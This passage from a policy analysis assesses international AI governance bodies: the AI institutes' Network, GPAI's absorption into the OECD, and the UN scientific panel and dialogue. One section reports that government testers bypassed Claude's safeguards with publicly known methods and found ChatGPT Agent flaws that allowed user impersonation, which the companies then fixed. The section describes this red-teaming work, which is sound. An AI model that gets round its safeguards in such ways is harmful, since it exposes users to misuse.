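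Much of the detail comes from a few members. The document refers ten times to NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated testing from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The center had released the guide as a draft for public comment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, and the Network links to that draft. NIST says the guide is for developers and companies that deploy AI as well as outside evaluators. The Network presents its own document as a complement with more specific advice for outside evaluators, for example on getting a model to show its full ability. The document often refers them to British and Singaporean publications for further detail, and the two software packages it recommends, Inspect and Moonshot, come from Britain and Singapore.

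There is no clear public case yet of an outside evaluator following the guidance. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished it on 24 July 2026 in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, but Australia helped to write it. A test report that cites the document to explain its choices, or a government contract that requires evaluators to follow it, would be better evidence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, which may give evaluators hired to meet that standard a reason to consult the guidance.

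Inspect already has outside users. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, switched to it from software it had built itself. Switching takes considerable effort for an organisation whose main work is testing, and METR now has a reason to care whether AISI maintains Inspect. But AISI released Inspect in May 2024, six months before the Network existed.

### British and American tests before release

In late 2024, the British and American institutes also worked together to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. They examined whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development, and compared them with earlier models. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it had tested. The institutes also tested Claude's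 safeguards, which the American testers bypassed in most cases using publicly known methods.

Unlike the Network's tests, such tests give a company results before release, when it can still add safeguards or delay the product. These two tests don't show that either company did so, and neither institute had the power to stop a release.

Later work provides better evidence that companies used the results. In 2025 American testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker impersonate a user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers reported weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response. Anthropic also redesigned part of its safeguards after the two institutes found ways around them. These are decisions by named companies based on particular results, so this testing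 belongs at least on the third step.

It is probably close to the fourth, because OpenAI and Anthropic have kept giving the institutes access since 2024. If the testing ended, the companies would lose the help of government testers, who have security expertise and may know about threats that a company does not. But access is voluntary, and a company could hire private testers instead. Nobody has seen what the companies would do if the institutes withdrew.

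Cooperation between the two institutes does not depend on the Network. They signed their own agreement in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, and the Network's guidance cites a paper they wrote together on how to analyse test records. If the Network closed, its strongest members would lose little of their ability to test new models. Kenya or Australia would lose more, because the Network gives them a part in testing and writing guidance that they would struggle to do alone.

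The strongest members therefore perform most of the function themselves, and the Network's output at present depends heavily on work that Britain, the United States and Singapore would have done anyway. The Network may acquire a function of its own by spreading the strongest members' methods, particularly to countries whose languages the large institutes cannot test well.

### A user, a date and something to copy

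EU negotiators needed a definition of AI to finish the AI Act, and the OECD gave them a sentence they could use almost unchanged. The institutes reported specific flaws to OpenAI in a product that people were already using, and its engineers could reproduce and fix them. In both cases, as with the WHO's list of influenza strains, the user was known in advance and needed the result by a particular time.

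GPAI's products usually lacked at least one of these features. The SME portal came in a form that governments could copy, and four were willing to test it, but none needed it by a particular date. The American request in 2023 had a user and some urgency, but the experts responded with a meeting and a plan for another project. The detection proposal came closest to having every feature, because it offered a short rule to lawmakers who were still negotiating. The Network's guidance is easy to copy, but no evaluator was waiting for it.

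The sceptics could reply that the user and the date are just forms of demand, and that the EU would have found a definition somewhere. They are probably right, and demand explains why the EU's negotiators were looking for text. But it does not explain why they copied the OECD's definition so closely. The EU also wanted a rule on AI-generated content in 2023, and its negotiators did not adopt GPAI's wording for it.

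## How bodies merge, hand over or change their name

Governments rarely close an international body just because few people use its work. They can leave it running, merge it with a stronger organisation, pass its unfinished work to a successor or rename it. In 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work, and the UN advisory body handed its proposals to the General Assembly. In 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name. Such changes can keep a useful task going, but they can also make it harder to notice that a task is no longer being done.

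### How often organisations end or go dormant

Older international organisations give a rough idea of what to expect. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) no longer existed in 2015. The count covers only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. An organisation counted as having ended if its members dissolved it, its founding treaty expired, another organisation absorbed or replaced it, or it showed no activity for more than ten years.

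Just under half of these organisations passed on at least some of their tasks when they ended. Successors replaced 61 of them, and another 40 merged with an existing organisation or joined it. Most of the rest either closed by their members' decision (58) or faded away (48). The average age at the end was 23 years, but 47 organisations lasted less than ten. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end than economic ones, and those that did end were especially likely to merge or have a successor. GPAI lasted only four years as a separate partnership, but it ended in a fairly typical way for a technical body.

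Stalled organisations are harder to count. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, tried to count them among 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. Gray classed an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress on its mandate, as a "zombie" if it kept its offices and remained somewhat active but fell short of its goals, and as dead if it existed in name only. About 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead.

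Gray measured progress by trade. A standard economic model predicts how much two countries should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared language, border or colonial history. Suppose the model predicts $10 billion of trade among an organisation's members in a given year. Gray would class the organisation as alive if they traded $11 billion, and as a zombie if they traded $9 billion but it still held meetings.

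The 38% therefore depends heavily on how well trade reflects what an organisation does. A war between members can depress trade however good the secretariat is, and close neighbours may trade freely without its help. Trade figures also fail to capture the work of organisations that become useful at something else. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade after its founding in 1975, but it turned to security in 1990 and now has what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements.

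These base rates only partly apply to AI partnerships. GPAI had no founding treaty, and the 561 organisations don't include bodies created by an existing organisation, such as the UN panel. Informal partnerships are easier to close than treaty organisations, so they may end more often. But they also cost little to maintain, so governments have less reason to close one that has stalled.

According to Gray, organisations stay alive when their secretariats can attract talented staff and act with some independence. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, which was relatively prosperous when CARICOM was founded but later became poor and violent. A review that CARICOM commissioned found that young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs. GPAI's secretariat lost staff quickly even though it was in Paris, so an attractive city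 was evidently not enough without a steady budget.

### How GPAI joined the OECD

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members negotiated that year but could not agree on a replacement, so they extended the agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024. Ministers did not yet seem to want a merger. At their 2023 summit they promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", according to their July 2024 declaration announcing the merger (GPAI, 2024).

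A working group of 18 members met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council, which represented member governments:

- GPAI could keep its existing structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD.
- GPAI and the OECD could form a joint partnership under the GPAI name.

The council chose the joint partnership at the same meeting. Time pressure probably contributed to the decision, because an independent GPAI would have needed a new host, new contracts and new funding in less than four months.

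Most of the changes that members requested after that concerned status. On 4 June the council wanted the plan to be clearer about the role of the expert centres, and one member then asked for more detail on equal standing and control of the budget. The council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, two days before the old arrangement ended. Under GPAI's procedure, silence counted as approval.

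All members of the new partnership have equal rights in all discussions and decisions, whether or not they belong to the OECD, and the plenary decides by consensus. The expert centres, business, trade unions, civil society and the leaders of the expert working groups attend its meetings as observers, who can speak but take no part in decisions.

This reduced the formal power of people outside government, who had held a majority on the old steering committee. They still sit on the new steering group, where each expert centre has a seat, but the group can only prepare proposals for the plenary. The experts therefore gained regular contact with officials but lost much of their control over the agenda.

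In return, the experts can still run projects outside the common programme and its budget, under a separate label. The label's logo is meant to show that a project is linked to GPAI but that the plenary has not approved it. Members can comment beforehand, but the plan contains no procedure for stopping a project, so the experts keep some of their old freedom.

A merger between equals creates a new organisation, while in an absorption one organisation carries on and takes in the other. What GPAI's ministers called an "integrated partnership" was administratively much closer to an absorption, since it works under the OECD's rules of procedure, with OECD staff and as part of the OECD's budget. The political bargain was more balanced, because OECD countries gave non-members such as India and Senegal an equal say over a programme that the OECD had previously run for its own members.

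### What GPAI has done since

The merger combined GPAI's experts and their four working groups with the OECD's network of AI experts, which had six groups on subjects including AI incidents, risk and computing power.

Ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea in the chair. According to GPAI, they highlighted six priorities:

- more tracking of countries' AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment
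- wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework, and a form that is easier to use
- continued analysis of new developments such as AI agents
- more open-source tools in the catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit for governments, written together with countries and organisations outside GPAI
- work on AI in agriculture and other important sectors

The three expert centres reported separately on pilot projects, competitions and work with young people.

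The more favourable reading, which ministers share, is that GPAI has gained a function by connecting research with policy. The policy toolkit could become good evidence of this, because it is also meant for users beyond the member countries. A ministry would be relying on GPAI if it used the toolkit to write a national strategy and then used it again for the next one.

On a less flattering reading, GPAI has become a name for work the OECD would do anyway. The policy database, the tools catalogue and the reporting framework all began at the OECD. If the GPAI name disappeared, the same staff could continue nearly all of the six priorities under the OECD's name, and most users would not need to replace anything.

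The evidence so far favours this second reading, but the name still matters to the eight member countries outside the OECD. They would lose their votes if GPAI disappeared, and a government such as India's can promote a GPAI tool as partly its own. This may eventually help the OECD's work reach countries that would otherwise ignore it, but so far ministers have shown only that they value the arrangement.

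### What became of the UN advisory body's proposals

The UN advisory body, which had no secretariat or brand to preserve, closed after publishing *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. It left seven recommendations for others to carry out. Governments took up two of them in the Global Digital Compact, adopted on 22 September, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). After several months of negotiations in New York, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 to set up the UN panel and the UN dialogue.

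| Recommendation | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Commitment to create it | UN panel, with 40 members and a preliminary report |
| Policy dialogue | Commitment to start it | UN dialogue, with one session held and a second due in May 2027 |
| Global fund for AI | Request for consultations on voluntary financing | Proposal from Guterres, with funding and operation still open in July 2026 |
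| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Request for a plan for a wider technology office | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also coordinates the UN panel's secretariat |
| Capacity development network | Promises of partnerships on training and access | No new body in resolution 79/325 |
| Standards exchange | Call for standards organisations to cooperate | No new body in resolution 79/325 |
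| Data framework | Request for a working group on data governance | No new body in resolution 79/325 |

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) covers only the panel and the dialogue. These were among the cheapest proposals, since governments could create a group of scientists and a two-day meeting largely within existing budgets, whereas the fund would have needed new money every year. Before the Geneva session, governments ranked capacity-building first, so many of them have reason to think this was a poor choice of proposals.

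The timing makes the advisory body's influence harder to judge. Its final report and the Compact appeared in the same month, and 193 governments could hardly have negotiated a text in the few weeks between them. Either the negotiators learned of the proposals earlier, or they and the advisory body developed similar ideas in parallel. The first explanation seems likely because the Compact closely resembles the proposals in containing both a scientific panel and a separate policy dialogue.

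If so, the advisory body reached the third step of the use scale, because governments used its proposals in a decision. It could not have reached the fourth step after closing, but it did not need to, and a body that closes after answering one question costs less than one that stays open to look for others.

### What the first UN dialogue produced

Before the Geneva session, Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of its two co-chairs, said the process aimed for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. On 6 and 7 July 2026, governments and other participants discussed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety and trust, and human rights and oversight.

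Accounts differ on how many people came. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

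Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030 at the meeting. Richardson reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* that the UN also launched an AI Resource Hub there. But the dialogue's main product was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs released on 8 September. They wrote it in their own names, so it does not commit any government.

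The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office:

- AI can support development if countries weigh its risks and gain the capacity to use it, which takes more than access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine who benefits, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
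- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

Most governments could accept these points without changing any policy. The point on human rights is also more contested than it looks. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, and no shared position among the other statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly mentioned human rights law, while Türkiye and Japan did not.

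Counting words can exaggerate such a division. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so at least one member of the group supports language that its joint statement left out. Japan's silence in one short speech is also weak evidence of opposition. But the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, so the convergence was probably strongest on protecting children and weaker on rights in general.

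The blog presents access to technology as the most promising subject for actual commitments, because it recurred across the statements and fits the UN's work on development. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, gives more prominence to child protection. Either subject would be specific enough for governments to make promises that others could check, but governments made none in Geneva on either. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants welcomed the first real opening for poorer countries, while others found the debate abstract.

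### What is set for New York

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. They have a harder task than their predecessors, who could describe disagreement without resolving it. The new co-chairs must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

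This gives the dialogue a user and a date, which it lacked in Geneva. But the text will need support from governments, including the United States, that disagree about whether the UN should do this at all. The easiest text to agree on would repeat the four points from Geneva in slightly different words. An understanding on how countries should report harm to children from chatbots, for example, would be much more useful, because a regulator could act on it.

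The dialogue's mandate also ends before the panel's, although the panel must present its findings at every dialogue. Unless governments extend the mandate, the panel will have no dialogue at which to present its 2028 report. An extension would solve that problem, but it wouldn't prove that the meetings have a function, since governments often renew a meeting because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

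### The Network without "safety"

The Network's members confirmed its new name in San Diego in early December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) focused on the removal of "safety". The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In its announcement, it used "safety" only in the old name and stressed public trust and the adoption of AI. The British and American institutes had removed the word from their own names earlier that year.

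The Network's original mission statement already included research and testing, so CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* overstates the change when it describes a move from a narrower focus on "institutional safety frameworks" to rigorous, comparable measurement. Comparing the four tasks in that statement with the Network's later work shows the change more accurately.

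| Task in the 2024 mission statement | Work since the new name |
|---|---|
| Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Emphasis on the science of measuring and evaluating AI |
| Common testing practices, possibly with joint exercises | General principles for evaluation in February 2026; the three joint tests all came earlier |
| Shared approaches to matters such as interpreting results | Best-practice guidance in July 2026, which leaves interpretation out |
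| Tools and information for countries at all levels of development | Public guidance, but the same ten members |

Testing has lasted longer than the members' other tasks, though they have moved from running tests together to writing about how to run them. When they met in Vancouver under the old name, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the purpose as advancing "AI safety science". The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that members discussed the science of AI evaluation with companies and civil society groups at their 2026 meeting in Seoul.

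The renaming can be seen as survival largely because the United States remained a member. It had stayed out of the last two joint tests, but its institute then hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 NIST said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, which suggests Washington thought the body worth influencing. The new name may not have caused this, since the Americans also had their own guide to promote. Still, if the Network had kept its name and lost the United States, it would have had less expertise and less access to the leading companies.

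Gray's research gives some reason to be suspicious of name changes, because zombie organisations often rename themselves to appear revived. Central American governments gave their integration efforts three names with little change in membership or mandate, and efforts in Central Asia changed in similar ways five times in about twenty years. The Network also kept the same members when it changed its name, but it published practical guidance within eight months, so it does not fit the pattern of a name change followed by inactivity.

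It is more plausible that the Network has lost part of its purpose. Tests can show that a model is good at finding software flaws, but someone still has to decide whether that makes it too dangerous to release. The Network never had the power to make that decision, and its old mission statement did not include it. The statement did cover work on risks and on what test results mean, and both have received less attention since. A fourth joint test could do much to answer this concern, particularly if it examined a dangerous capability in a model that a company has not yet released.
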